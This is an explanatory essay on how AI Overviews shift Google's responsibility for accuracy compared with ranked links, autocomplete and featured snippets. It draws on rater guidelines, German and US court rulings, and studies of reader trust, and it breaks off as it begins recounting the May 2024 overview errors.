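# From ranked links to direct answers: how AI summaries change a search engine's responsibility for accuracy

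## What a search engine does when it lists links and when it writes an answer

A search engine finds web pages in response to a query. For most of its history Google, which runs the best-known one, replied with a list of links ranked by estimated relevance, each with the title, address and a short extract of a page that someone else had written. In May 2024 it began to show users in the United States AI Overviews, usually above that list. An AI Overview is a summary that Google's own language model writes from several sources, with links to them. A language model is software that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Google also runs AI Mode, a conversational search page where the written answer replaces the list as the main result.

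When Google lists links, it is in effect suggesting pages that may help, but when it writes a summary, it is telling the reader what is true. People have argued since the feature's first weeks, when some overviews gave absurd advice, about whether summaries oblige Google to be right more often, or to take more care, than links did. Much of the argument depends on where the words on the screen come from.

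### Where the words come from

In its guide for website owners, Google divides ordinary search into three stages: crawling, indexing and serving. During crawling, automated programs follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find. During indexing, software analyses the text and images, groups pages with similar content, picks one page to represent each group, and stores the results in a large database. Serving begins when somebody types a query. Software searches the index for matching pages and orders them by hundreds of factors, which can include the searcher's location, language and device, so "bicycle repair shops" brings up different results in Paris and in Hong Kong.

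Google's stated aim at that last stage is to return the results it believes are "the highest quality and most relevant to the user's query". Quality may include accuracy, but Google does not describe any step in which it checks a page's statements against the facts. None of these stages produces a new sentence about the subject of the query.

With the featured snippet, which Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Surges Across 9 Industries* dates to 2014, a search engine also extracts text. Software selects a passage from one web page and copies it into a box above the links. The snippet is a much narrower selection than a page of results and looks like an answer, but its words were still written by whoever wrote the page.

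AI Overviews work by retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which a language model writes its answer after a search has supplied it with documents. In outline:

1. The engine searches for documents that bear on the query.
2. It gives the model text from those documents along with the query.
3. The model writes an answer. **This is where new wording first appears.**
4. The reader sees the answer with links to pages that should support it.

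According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), Google's AI Overviews combine a custom Gemini model with the ordinary ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. The design is meant to let readers trace every claim to a specific retrieved source. Google says it shows an overview where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses" and holds back on "sensitive, explicit, rapidly evolving, or dangerous topics", but it does not publish the criteria or thresholds it uses.

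The retrieved text constrains what the model writes at step 3 but does not fully determine it. The model can merge sentences from two pages into one that neither author would agree with. It can drop a qualifier such as "unless", or add something from its training that none of the documents contains. Google says that overviews "generally don't hallucinate", or make things up, "in the ways that other LLM experiences might", and it is reasonable to expect retrieval to help. But as Xu and colleagues note, earlier research found that retrieval does not eliminate invented statements or wrong citations, and the error rates researchers have since measured for overviews are not negligible.

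### One query in three formats

A worried person might search for "can dogs eat grapes". Dogs shouldn't eat them, because grapes and raisins can cause kidney failure in dogs. Suppose the search engine's index holds a veterinary charity's page with a clear warning, a pet blog that recommends grapes as a treat, and a forum thread in which people disagree.

When Google lists links, all three pages appear in an order Google chose, but with text that other people wrote. The dog's owner must decide which page to open, work out that a veterinary charity is a better guide than a blog, and read. This is slow, and some owners will pick the blog, but anyone who looks at two results will notice that they disagree.

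In a featured snippet, the owner sees one line in a box: "Grapes are toxic to dogs, even in small amounts." The charity wrote the line, but Google chose the page and where to cut the text. The cut matters if the charity's next sentence was about what to do when the dog has already eaten some. The charity's web address appears next to the passage, and the owner still has to decide whether to trust the charity and whether to read on.

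In an AI Overview, the owner might see: "No. Grapes and raisins can cause kidney failure in dogs, and even a few may be dangerous," followed by links to the charity and the forum. Google's model produced that wording, which appears on none of the three pages. Google's systems also chose the sources, and Google decided to put the answer first. Strictly speaking, the owner now has more to do than before, because they must check the answer against the pages and then judge the pages. Yet the answer reads as finished, and the owner doesn't see how the sources were compared.

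The links below an overview are an unreliable guide to how the model produced it. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the web domains cited in overviews did not appear among the first-page results for the same query, so an owner who scans the ordinary links may miss sources the model used. *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* (Schwartz, 2026) describes overviews that push the ordinary results further down the page, which can add to the difficulty. Search Engine Roundtable (2026), a news site about search, reported in its November roundup that some overviews no longer carry the "AI Overview" label, so a reader may have trouble telling who wrote the answer.

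### Assertion, accuracy and grounding

An assertion is a speech act (something done by speaking, like promising) that presents a claim as true and makes the speaker answerable for it. When Google lists the pet blog, it asserts at most that the blog is relevant to the query, which is true even though the blog is wrong about grapes. The sentence in the overview, however, is a claim about dogs, and if anyone asserts it, Google is the obvious candidate, because nobody else has put forward that sentence.

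No person at Google read or believed the sentence in an AI summary before it went out, so one could argue that nobody asserted it. One could also argue that the attached links show Google is only reporting what others claim. The second argument seems weaker when the sentence contains no "according to", because a newspaper that prints a flat statement with a footnote has still made the statement.

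Accuracy is whether what an answer tells the reader is true, judged independently of its cited sources. Grounding is whether the cited pages support it. People often treat these as one thing, and they come apart in both directions:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "Grapes can poison dogs", with a link to the charity's page, where the same warning stands | "A few grapes make a healthy treat", with a link to the blog that recommends them |
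| **Ungrounded** | "Raisins are dangerous too", with a link to a page that covers only grapes | "Peeled grapes are safe", with a link to the charity's page, where there is no such claim |

A grounded but false answer is hard to catch by checking its sources. An owner who clicks the link will find the bad advice confirmed. A researcher who compares overviews with their citations will count the answer as a success, and the true but unsupported remark about raisins as a failure. Better grounding helps, but it makes an answer only as accurate as the pages the system picked.

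There is also the error of omission, where everything stated is true but something the reader needed is missing. An overview might correctly warn that grapes are poisonous and leave out that an owner whose dog has just eaten some should ring a vet at once, without waiting for symptoms. That answer passes on accuracy and on grounding, and it could still cost the dog its life. Ranked links carry less of this risk, since the owner who opens the charity's page has the whole page, while anyone who writes a summary has to decide what to leave out. (The word has a different use in Xu and colleagues, who call it an omission when the cited page does not address a claim. In the terms used here that is a failure of grounding.)

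### Three senses of responsibility

When people call Google responsible for an overview, they may mean that it is morally to blame, that it broke its own rules, or that a court can hold it liable.

Moral responsibility concerns what Google owes the owner and whether the owner can fairly blame it if the dog is harmed. Both depend on what Google could foresee, how far it invited the owner to rely on its answer, and how much checking we can expect from a person in a hurry. Google could be morally to blame even if no statute applied and no court would hear the case.

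A company sets its own quality rules and can change them when it likes. Google describes overviews as "built to surface information that is backed up by top web results", a phrase that Xu and colleagues quote. Read literally, this description covers whether top results support an overview, but not whether the overview is accurate. An overview that repeats the blog's advice about healthy treats would meet this standard if the blog ranked high enough. Google asks more of web publishers. According to Search Engine Roundtable's roundup, it recently updated its documentation to tell them to fact-check and review all AI content. It is hard to see how people could do the same for every overview before a reader sees it.

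Legal liability is about whether a court can order Google to pay or to stop. It varies by country and by who is complaining. A defamation claim, for instance, belongs to the person or firm that the false statement is about, so a reader who merely believed the statement would need some other ground. Liability can also begin at different points. Under notice-based liability, the operator becomes liable only if it is told of a clear violation and fails to act. Under direct liability, the operator is liable for its own statement as soon as it makes the statement. To choose between them, a court has to decide whose statement an overview is. This is close to the question about assertion above, but the court must answer it from statutes and precedents.

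The different senses of responsibility are easy to confuse. If a court rules that Google is not liable for an overview, Google may still have treated the reader badly. Google can also correct an overview under its own policy without admitting a legal duty.

### How many searches get a written answer

In May 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at the company's annual conference that AI Overviews had 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode about 1 billion (Cai, 2026). These are Google's own counts, and they do not measure how often a user sees an overview.

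Published figures for the share of searches that bring up an AI summary range from under 14% to almost 90%. Most come from companies that sell search data to marketers, and each counts something different. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overview Data Looks Different For Commercial Queries* covers the Peec AI figure in the table below, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) covers the Similarweb and Semrush figures. The BrightEdge figure comes from the Search Engine Journal article that dates the featured snippet. The seoClarity and SE Ranking figures come from Search Engine Roundtable's *Over 80% Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews* (October 2026).

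| Who counted | When (2026) | What they counted | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrightEdge | February | Queries that it tracks | Nearly half |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April | 55,393 trending queries, US | 13.7% |
| Peec AI | April | 500,000 mostly commercial prompts | About 87% |
| Similarweb | July | All queries | About 43% |
| Semrush | July | All queries | About 48% |
| seoClarity | Around September | Queries, all industries | Over 62% |
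| SE Ranking | October | Brand-name searches, US | 82.5% |

Search Engine Roundtable claims that AI overviews now appear on more than 80% of all Google searches, but the evidence from the three trackers it cites is weaker than its headline suggests. SE Ranking's figure of 82.5% covers only searches for brand names in the United States, and the writer assumes that many other searches would come out higher. seoClarity's figure is just over 62%, ranging from 55% to 84% by industry. The article also cites a live Semrush chart but gives no number from it. *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* (Southern, 2026) also reports tracking that found overviews on most of the brand-name searches checked. Together, these sources suggest that by autumn 2026 more than half of searches probably brought up an overview, at least in the United States, and that the 80% figure is well supported only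 for brand names there.

The low figure from Xu and colleagues probably reflects their sample of trending queries, which lean towards breaking news. Google says it limits overviews on fast-moving topics. Their more important finding is that overviews appeared on 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. Someone who types a question usually wants to be told something, so written answers appear most often where readers are most likely to take them as assertions. Coverage is also heavy in healthcare, where BrightEdge found overviews on 88% of queries by December 2025, according to Search Engine Journal.

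The rate in France was zero because Google had not launched the feature there when Peec AI took its sample. Elsewhere, results pages that contain only links are becoming less common. According to Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, Pichai said on the third-quarter earnings call of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that Google is merging AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional Search into one experience.

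## Ranked links: the standard for an engine that only points

In classic search, Google aimed to rank relevant pages from reputable sources, and courts required it at most to act on a result after someone had reported a violation of the law. Neither this aim nor the legal requirement made Google responsible for whether a listed page was true, although accuracy mattered more in Google's own rules than this suggests.

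### How Google grades its results

Google describes a good result most fully in the manual it gives to its search quality raters, the contractors who score samples of search results. The current edition, dated 11 September 2025, is 182 pages long. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google put the number of raters at about 16,000 in November 2023 and that outside firms employ all of them.

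A rater receives a query, a location and some results, and gives two kinds of score:

- **Page Quality** measures how well a page achieves its purpose, on a scale from Lowest to Highest. A page with a harmful or deceptive purpose gets Lowest at once. Otherwise the rater weighs the content, the reputation of the site and its authors, and what Google calls E-E-A-T: experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust.
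- **Needs Met** measures how well a result serves the person who typed the query, from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets. An excellent page can fail here if it answers a different question.

Google's rater manual, *General Guidelines* (2025), requires raters to consider whether an informational page is factually accurate when they rate its Page Quality. Rijo reports that in March 2024 Google also made significant factual inaccuracies a mark of an untrustworthy page. But raters weigh accuracy alongside effort, originality and skill, and Google tells them not to treat trivial mistakes, such as a wrong height for a celebrity, as harmful misinformation. They research doubtful claims only "to the extent the task time allows".

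Much of the work is therefore about reputation. In one of the manual's examples, Google cites a Wikipedia article and news coverage that place the Cleveland Clinic among the best hospitals in the United States, and concludes that users can trust the medical information on its website. This is a sensible way to judge a source when nobody has time to check every sentence, but it is a judgement about the clinic, and a particular page on its site could still be wrong.

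No single rating moves a page up or down. Google says people could never rate every page on the web, so it uses the ratings to measure how well its systems work and to give them examples of helpful and unhelpful results. Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, testified in a US federal court that the company combines ratings from a sample of queries into a 0-to-100 score called information satisfaction. He estimated that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the score by about half a point. By that estimate, one false page, even a dangerous one, would change the score far too little to notice.

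Google also uses raters to compare results with and without a proposed change. Rijo reports that Google ran 124,942 of these side-by-side experiments in 2023, and that court records show the ratings supply some of the training data for ranking systems. In May 2026, John Mueller of Google cautioned that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking". Search Engine Roundtable replied that they do show which pages Google wants to rank, which seems a fair reading. The guidelines are good evidence of what Google was aiming for, but much weaker evidence of what any given searcher saw.

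### "Your Money or Your Life"

Google holds pages to stricter rules if they cover "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) topics, where content could significantly affect people's health, financial stability or safety, or the welfare of society. A topic can qualify because it is dangerous in itself, such as violent extremism, or because mistakes about it could do harm, such as the symptoms of a heart attack or the rules on who can vote.

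Google treats the category as a spectrum and gives raters examples along it:

| Kind of content | Clearly YMYL | Possibly YMYL | Unlikely to be YMYL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Evacuation routes for a tsunami | Weather forecast | Music award winners |
| Advice | When to go to the emergency room | How often to replace a toothbrush | How often to wash jeans |
| Shopping and reviews | Buying prescription drugs | Review of a type of car | Buying pencils |

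In doubtful cases, a rater asks whether a careful person would turn to experts to prevent harm, and whether even minor inaccuracies could be harmful. If so, the topic is probably YMYL, but it probably isn't if most people would be content to ask a friend. Whether dogs can eat grapes is hard to classify because Google defines the category by harm to people and society, but a careful owner would certainly want a vet's answer.

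On a clear YMYL topic, a page that gives information or advice should be accurate and agree with well-established expert consensus. Raters judge the site's reputation by what experts in the field think of it. Google also lets pages based on personal experience rate well, such as a forum where patients describe how they cope with liver cancer treatment, but a comparison of treatments and life expectancies should come from experts. A page with harmfully misleading information, such as the claim that lemons cure cancer, gets the Lowest rating even if the page comes from an official or expert source.

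Google already held links to a higher standard when errors could do more harm. Someone who wants AI Overviews to be more careful about medicine than about music awards is asking Google to apply a principle it has long accepted. The September 2025 edition of its rater guidelines includes examples of how to rate AI Overviews, although Google told Search Engine Land that this was a minor update (*Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*). Under the YMYL rules, however, Google did not promise searchers that the top-ranked page was correct.

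### Germany: a duty to act on notice

The leading German case involved two people whom other internet users had attacked on websites that appeared in Google's results. They wanted Google to filter those sites out of future searches, tell them who had written the posts, and pay damages, according to Reuters' *Google not obligated to vet websites, German court rules* (2018).

On 27 February 2018, Germany's highest court for civil and criminal matters, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), ruled for Google in case VI ZR 489/16. The judges held that a search engine operator does not have to examine pages before linking to them and can wait for "concrete evidence" of a violation, as DW's *Google wins German 'offensive links' case* (2018) recounts. Once it has such evidence, it must react. This is notice-based liability, and German law calls an operator in this position an indirect interferer.

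Presiding judge Gregor Galke said that making Google check every link would in effect paralyse the service, according to *German appeals court says Google doesn't have to check links* (2018). Search Engine Land quotes the argument that without search engines, people could make no meaningful use of the internet because of its "unmanageable flood of data". The headnotes to the judgment, BGH (2018), also refer to Google's interest in designing its own site and pursuing its business model.

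Other German courts ruled similarly. *Google liable if aware of breaches of the law* (Beckendorf, 2016) reports that the Cologne Regional Court had held in September 2015 that Google can be liable for unlawful content on other people's websites if somebody has informed it of the content and it has not taken suitable steps to block it. In copyright, the BGH gave search engines lighter duties than ordinary websites that post links. Wolters Kluwer's *The German Bundesgerichtshof applies the latest CJEU case law* attributes this to the role search engines play in internet users' fundamental rights. After a notice, the operator must use a word filter, but the ruling left open whether it might also have to remove links to an entire rogue site.

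These reasons concern the burden of checking pages that Google did not write and the value of having a search engine. They would justify the rule even if a large share of the linked pages were false. They apply less well to a sentence that Google's own system wrote, and in 2026 a Munich court declined to extend the rule to AI Overviews.

Notice-based liability also helps only people whose rights a page violates, so it was never a general remedy for false search results. Bad advice about grapes, for example, does not ordinarily violate anyone's rights.

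### United States: protection even after a complaint

American law went further in Google's favour. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the central statute, bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher of content that someone else supplied. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, decided on 22 July 2016, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit applied it to the short extract under a link.

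Colin O'Kroley objected to a Google result for his name, labelled "Texas Advance Sheet", that contained the words "indecency with a child in Trial Court Cause N" followed, after an ellipsis, by "Colin O'Kroley v Pringle". He had never been involved in such a case. ABA Journal's *$19 trillion suit over Google search result is tossed by 6th Circuit* explains that the extract placed two unrelated cases side by side, which anyone who opened the page could have seen. O'Kroley's claims included "cyber-bullying" and "psychological torture", and he demanded $19.2 trillion. Eric Goldman writes about the sum with some amusement in his blog post *Search Engine Snippets Protected by Section 230* (2016).

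The extract was misleading, even if the size of the claim makes the case hard to take seriously. The judges nevertheless upheld the dismissal, reasoning that a separate entity had created the text and that Google had merely provided access to it and reproduced it. According to Justia's summary, *O'Kroley v. Fastcase, Inc* (2016), Google's software had removed spaces and altered the font, and Google had kept the result up after O'Kroley complained. The court held that Section 230 covered all of this.

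In Germany, a sufficiently concrete complaint starts the operator's duty to act, whereas in the United States, Google was immune in *O'Kroley* even though it knew about the objection and did nothing.

The case also shows that copied words can mislead. Each fragment came from the source page, but the way software cut and joined them created a false impression. The court treated that selection as part of handling another party's content. Its reasoning relied on someone else having created the text, so it does not settle what happens when Google's own model writes a new sentence.

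### Is a ranking an opinion?

Both bodies of law treat the linked text as someone else's. But the order of the links is Google's own work, and it is hard to argue that ranking one page first and another fortieth expresses nothing.

An American court considered this point in *Search King v. Google*. Search King's advertising network sold space on other people's websites and set prices partly by PageRank, a score Google computed from the links between pages. The company sued in 2002, alleging that Google had deliberately lowered its score. Pinsent Masons' *Google wins search rankings case* notes that the network competed with Google's own advertising sales, so Search King could at least point to a motive. Search King's score recovered in November 2002, but the company continued the lawsuit "as a matter of principle".

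In January 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma denied Search King a preliminary injunction against Google. Internet Library, a collection of case summaries, records that the court found Search King unlikely to win even though a lower ranking had reduced traffic to its sites. The court viewed a ranking as an opinion, which the First Amendment protects. It dismissed the case that May, calling PageRank scores "fundamentally subjective in nature".

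In *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results*, a 2012 paper commissioned by Google, law professor Eugene Volokh and lawyer Donald Falk build on the decision and also cite *Langdon v. Google*, where a court refused to order Google and Microsoft to list a man's website prominently. They compare a search engine to a newspaper or a site such as the Drudge Report, which consists largely of links to other people's stories. They argue that the people who run these services all have to decide what to include and in what order, and that those decisions are editorial judgements about what readers will find interesting and valuable.

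One objection is that a formula produces the ranking and no person holds the opinion. Princeton CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing* suggests that PageRank reflects human judgement only indirectly, by collecting the choices of everyone who links to a page. Search King's lawyer pointed out that Google had patented PageRank and that its inventors had presented it as objective, and he asked how anyone could "invent" an opinion. The post answers that something can be both an opinion and the result of a calculation, which seems right. A film critic who scored every film by a fixed formula would still be giving an opinion, because somebody had to choose what the formula rewards.

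If rankings are opinions, the premise that a search engine asserts nothing by linking to a page is false. A defender of the lower standard for links can reply that calling a page the most relevant to a query is different from calling it true. When someone searches for the title of a famous hoax, the best result may well be the hoax itself, and Google would be right to rank it first.

That reply works better for some queries than for others. Google's overview of its rater guidelines, *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), describes search as a way to find "helpful, relevant, and reliable information" and tells raters that medical results should be authoritative and trustworthy. A high position for a medical query thus implies roughly that the source is sound as well as relevant, but it does not vouch for each sentence. A librarian who hands over a book on poisons suggests that the book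 is reliable, but she has not told the reader that grapes are toxic. If the book turned out to be quackery, the reader could fairly complain about her choice.

When Google ranks links, it makes claims about the pages but says very little about the subject of the query. Summaries are different in this respect, but Google's responsibility for accuracy began before it introduced them.

### What the reader had to do

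This standard left readers to judge pages for themselves, and doing that properly takes more work than most people will put into an everyday search. Google's instructions to its raters give some idea of the work involved. Raters must spend a few minutes examining a page's content before reaching a conclusion. They must also look up the site's reputation in independent sources, because a page can "look great on the surface" and still be a scam.

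The judges in *O'Kroley* thought that a reader who clicked would discover the mistake. Techdirt's *Appeals Court Rejects Silly Case Against Google Over Search Results Summary* (2016) reproduces the passage in which they assumed, merely for the sake of argument, that some people look only at the previews. They offered no evidence about how people read a results page.

In *In Google We Trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues tracked the eye movements of students using Google to find answers, and secretly changed the order of the results for some of them. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the extracts there were less relevant to the task. Those given the worse order looked more carefully but were still less successful than students who saw Google's normal results.

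The participants were college students, and the experiment tested whether they could spot relevant pages, which is easier than spotting false ones. Even so, the result weakens any defense of the old standard that assumes readers judged the sources for themselves. The participants could see the alternatives, but many relied heavily on Google's ordering to judge them.

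## Autocomplete and featured snippets: answers before language models

Well before Google had a language model to write summaries, it had two features that gave searchers information directly instead of only linking to web pages, and some of that information was wrong. Autocomplete, which Google added to its German search engine in April 2009, suggests ways to finish a query while the user is still typing. The featured snippet, introduced in January 2014, answers the query with a passage from a web page.

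### Two words in a search box

Google suggests search queries as a user types and updates them with each letter. According to the BGH's *Google "Autocomplete"* judgment (2013), an algorithm picks the suggestions partly by counting how often other users have entered each combination of words. Nobody at Google writes the suggestions, which don't have to appear on any web page.

In May 2010 a German businessman, whom the published judgment calls R.S., found that Google completed his name with "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). He had founded a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics through network marketing. He and the company said he had nothing to do with Scientology, nobody had opened a fraud investigation against him, and no search result connected him with either word. They quickly obtained an interim injunction, and the suggestions disappeared after Google's contact in Germany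 received it. But Google would not accept the order as final, so they sued, and R.S. also asked for compensation.

They lost twice in Cologne. The appeal judges thought Google was asserting nothing about R.S. In their view, users could learn from the suggestions, at most, that other people had searched for these words together or that linked pages contained them, and R.S. had to accept this because it was true.

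The BGH disagreed on 14 May 2013 (case VI ZR 269/12). It reasoned that people looking for information in an "ocean of data" expect a real connection between the suggested words and their search term, or at least think one possible. Google designs the feature to be helpful, which attracts users and gives its business customers a larger audience, and popular combinations are often helpful because they reflect a real connection. In the court's reading, the suggestions therefore implied that R.S. had something to do with Scientology or fraud.

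The BGH's approach seems better suited to a product that people consult to learn things. What a phrase conveys depends on how a sensible reader takes it, and Google had given readers good reason to take its suggestions seriously. The Cologne reading was not absurd, though, because the BGH found a lot of meaning in two words without a verb, and many users know that people search for rumours.

### Google's own content, but only after notice

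The BGH went further and held that the harm was directly attributable to Google, because Google's program, not a third party, had analysed what users typed and joined the words together. The judges classed the suggestions as Google's "own" content under the German Telemedia Act, so Google could not use the act's lighter rules for companies that transmit or store other people's information. WILMap's *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, an entry in a Stanford database of internet liability law, describes Google in this case as a content creator and not an intermediary.

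One might expect direct liability to follow, but the judges reached notice-based liability instead, in three steps.

The court first weighed R.S.'s rights against Google's freedom of expression and freedom to do business, taking into account that users also benefit from the feature. It found that R.S.'s rights outweighed Google's because nobody has to tolerate false statements of fact, and the court had to assume at this stage that his account was correct.

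Next they asked what Google had done wrong. Developing the software was a lawful business activity not aimed at harming anyone, and a defamatory pairing could arise only because of what users typed. Google could therefore be at fault only for failing to take adequate precautions.

Finally, they required only the precautions one can reasonably expect of an operator. Checking every suggestion in advance would make the feature impossible to run, or at least unreasonably difficult. Filters might work for some areas, such as child pornography, but could not catch every violation of someone's personality rights. Google therefore had a duty to check only once it learned of a violation, and then had to prevent a repeat. The BGH sent the case back to Cologne to decide whether Google had breached this duty and whether it owed R.S. money.

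So a court can find that a statement is the search engine's own and still not require the company to act until someone complains. The second step matters most for later technology, because the judges could fault the company for failing to act only because the offending words came from users. That reasoning would be harder to apply to software that composed a claim no user had typed and no page contained.

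The rule seems to have been workable. *Google deletes terms from the autocomplete function*, an account by the German law firm LHR, reports that Google deleted suggestions soon after the firm complained on behalf of clients, despite a public impression that such a duty would endanger Google's whole business model. LHR was advertising its own success, however, and removing a few reported suggestions is far easier than checking all of them beforehand, a difference the BGH relied on.

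### How a quotation becomes an answer

According to its help page, Google shows a featured snippet when its systems determine that a short piece of a website can answer the query. Google does not publish the full method, but it has said that the software draws candidates from the top search results and favours text that closely matches the wording of the question. If Google is not confident that it has a precise answer, it may quote the answer to a similar question or show no snippet. A featured snippet puts the extract before the link, the reverse of an ordinary result, so the reader sees the content before learning who wrote it.

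A newspaper can quote a politician without endorsing her views, but it normally names her and makes clear that the words are hers. When Google answers a user's question with a featured snippet, it shows one passage in a box above everything else, sometimes with a few words pulled out in larger type, so it is natural to take the passage as Google's own answer. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Gives Details On Featured Snippets & What New Snippets May Come* (2018) describes snippets as "authoritative answers" and notes that Google's voice assistant also uses them for its replies.

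Google objects that snippets "aren't meant as a sole source of information", because the regular listings still appear below. This objection is fair on a screen, though less so when a smart speaker reads out one reply. Google names the source aloud and puts a link in its app, but someone cooking dinner is unlikely to look it up.

Some evidence suggests that the box affects readers. *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results* (Wu, Sanderson and colleagues, 2020), a controlled eye-tracking study, found that direct answers drew more attention than usual to the top of the results list. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), an audit of answers to pregnancy and baby-care questions, cites research by Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler which found that snippets can lead users to overestimate how trustworthy the information is. It also cites studies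 in which Wikipedia was the most common source, which suggests that much of this trust did people no harm.

### False snippets and Google's repairs

In January 2018, Google published an account of featured snippets, in which it said it had received "deserved criticism" in 2017 for showing snippets with the claims that women are evil or that Barack Obama was planning a coup. Google did not identify the pages it had quoted. It blamed its own systems for giving too little weight to the authority of sources for "rare and fringe queries".

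In a milder case, Google's snippet answered the question "How did the Romans tell time at night" with sundials, which don't work in the dark. Its systems had found plenty of pages about how Romans told time in general but too few about how they did it at night, so they showed the answer to the broader question. The quoted page went on to explain that Romans used water clocks at night, so the error lay in Google's choice of passage.

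Google also admitted that searches for "are reptiles good pets" and "are reptiles bad pets" returned contradictory snippets. Its systems tended to select pages that supported whatever the question suggested. The same tendency may have contributed to the more offensive cases, since a hateful page about women is more likely than a sensible one to match a question about whether they are evil. If so, better judgments about which sources were authoritative would fix only part of the problem.

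| Problem | What Google did or proposed by January 2018 |
|---|---|
| Offensive or conspiratorial snippets | Gave its quality raters more detailed examples of low-quality pages; sometimes showed no snippet |
| Sundials at night | Changed the answer to water clocks; considered labelling answers to similar questions |
| Contradictory advice on reptiles | Explored showing several snippets together |

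Google described such failures as exceptions and cited a 2017 test by Stone Temple, an outside firm, which found 97.4% accuracy for snippets and related formats. If that figure is right, about one answer in 38 was wrong. That is a good rate for a free service, but at Google's scale it still leaves many wrong answers. The figure also covers formats such as Knowledge Graph panels, so it does not measure the accuracy of quoted passages alone. It is also an average, which makes it a poor guide to accuracy on rare queries, where Google said its worst failures occurred. Google said that 15% of the queries it processes on a typical day are new to it.

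In August 2022 Google announced a check on what it calls callouts, the words in larger type above a snippet. For a question about how long sunlight takes to reach the earth, the callout is "8 and ⅓ minutes". The check uses a language model called MUM (Multitask Unified Model) to compare the callout with other high-quality sources and determine whether they agree, even if they use different words. Google's Pandu Nayak told Search Engine Roundtable that this agreement did not affect how links were ranked.

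This changed how Google handled accuracy. When it ranked links, it judged the quality of pages, but now it compared a particular claim with other sources before displaying it prominently. Google described the check only for callouts, not for the passage underneath. Sources can also agree on a mistake. The method should work best on well-covered subjects like the speed of light and worst on fringe questions, where there may be few good sources to compare.

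Google also changed how it handled questions with a false premise. Someone who asked when Snoopy, the cartoon dog, assassinated Abraham Lincoln had received a snippet with the date of Lincoln's death. The date was correct, but presenting it as the answer implied that Snoopy had killed him. Google said it had trained its systems to recognise such questions better and had cut the number of snippets shown for them by 40%. It also said these cases were uncommon even before the change.

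Google also began showing a notice that there "aren't many great results" for searches where its systems assigned low confidence to the results as a whole. This seems a sensible response to fringe questions, because it lets Google admit that it has no good answer.

### The dilemma of the direct answer

Martin Potthast, Matthias Hagen and Benno Stein, who research information retrieval, saw a more general problem behind such mistakes. *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021) traces how search engines went from collecting sources to recommending a single one, and then to extracting an answer from it. Users seem to like the convenience, but the researchers argue that it makes people less diligent, and that this drawback is larger than it first appears.

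Potthast described the trade-off in a 2019 seminar talk, summarised in *Conversational Search* (Anand, Cavedon and colleagues, 2020). Direct answers are fast and convenient, but they risk error and "a reduced hypothesis space for decision making", meaning that the reader considers fewer possible answers. Someone who sees a list of pages about reptiles will probably notice that owners disagree, but someone who sees one snippet may not realise that there is anything to decide, even if every sentence in it is accurate. Showing several snippets might help with this, while better fact-checking would do little.

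*Delphic Costs and Benefits in Web Search* (2023), an analysis of the time and effort people spend searching, points out that chatbots save people no time if they must check every answer. Direct answers in search results are likewise convenient mainly to the extent that people trust them unchecked. A search engine that offers them to save time should therefore expect that readers may not verify them.

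In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), a study in which people used both web search and a chat system, participants said they accepted a risk of misinformation in return for less effort. One accepted a reply from the chat system, saying, "That actually sounds logical, so with that, it's basically already answered." Chat replies may be more persuasive than a quoted passage, so the study is only indirect evidence about snippets.

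The argument is strongest as a description of what happens to the reader, but it probably overstates what readers gave up. The students who followed Google's ranking even after researchers had secretly changed it were not very careful with links either. For some queries, reading several websites would also waste the searcher's time. *Addressing People's Information Needs*, a study of answers on the results page, cites research in which searchers intended to find what they needed on that page for 27% of queries, often for something as simple as the spelling of a word.

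Google can also do some of the checking for readers, as it began to do with callouts in 2022, and a single check can serve everyone who asks the same question. If Google encourages people to stop comparing sources, it seems reasonable to expect it to compare them more carefully itself, at least where a mistake could hurt someone. Potthast, Hagen and Stein's trade-off implies that someone has to do this work if accuracy is not to suffer, though it doesn't prove that the duty is Google's.

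### An author to correct or sue

Despite its faults, a featured snippet can be traced to a particular page. A reader who doubts the warning about grapes can see that it comes from a veterinary charity and open the page for context. If the charity made a mistake, someone can report it, and Google's crawler can collect the new text once the charity corrects the page. A person defamed by the passage can try to sue its writer, even in the United States, where the *O'Kroley* judges held Google immune for text that came from others.

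This helps only if the author can be reached and is the one at fault. Some pages are anonymous, and in the sundial case the author had nothing to correct, so only Google could fix the answer. Usually, though, when a search engine quotes a page, either the author or the search engine can correct a mistake. R.S. could ask only Google to remove the suggestion pairing his name with "fraud", because the strangers who had typed the words together had not published them as a suggestion.

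## The first AI Overviews errors, May 2024

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States on 14 May 2024, and by 30 May it had explained why some of them were wrong. The errors became famous because they were silly. They are also good evidence of how a summary goes wrong, since journalists and Google traced several of them to particular web pages.

### Sixteen days in May

According to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*, Google introduced overviews in May 2023 as part of an opt-in experiment called the Search Generative Experience, and in March 2024 it began testing them on some people who had not signed up.

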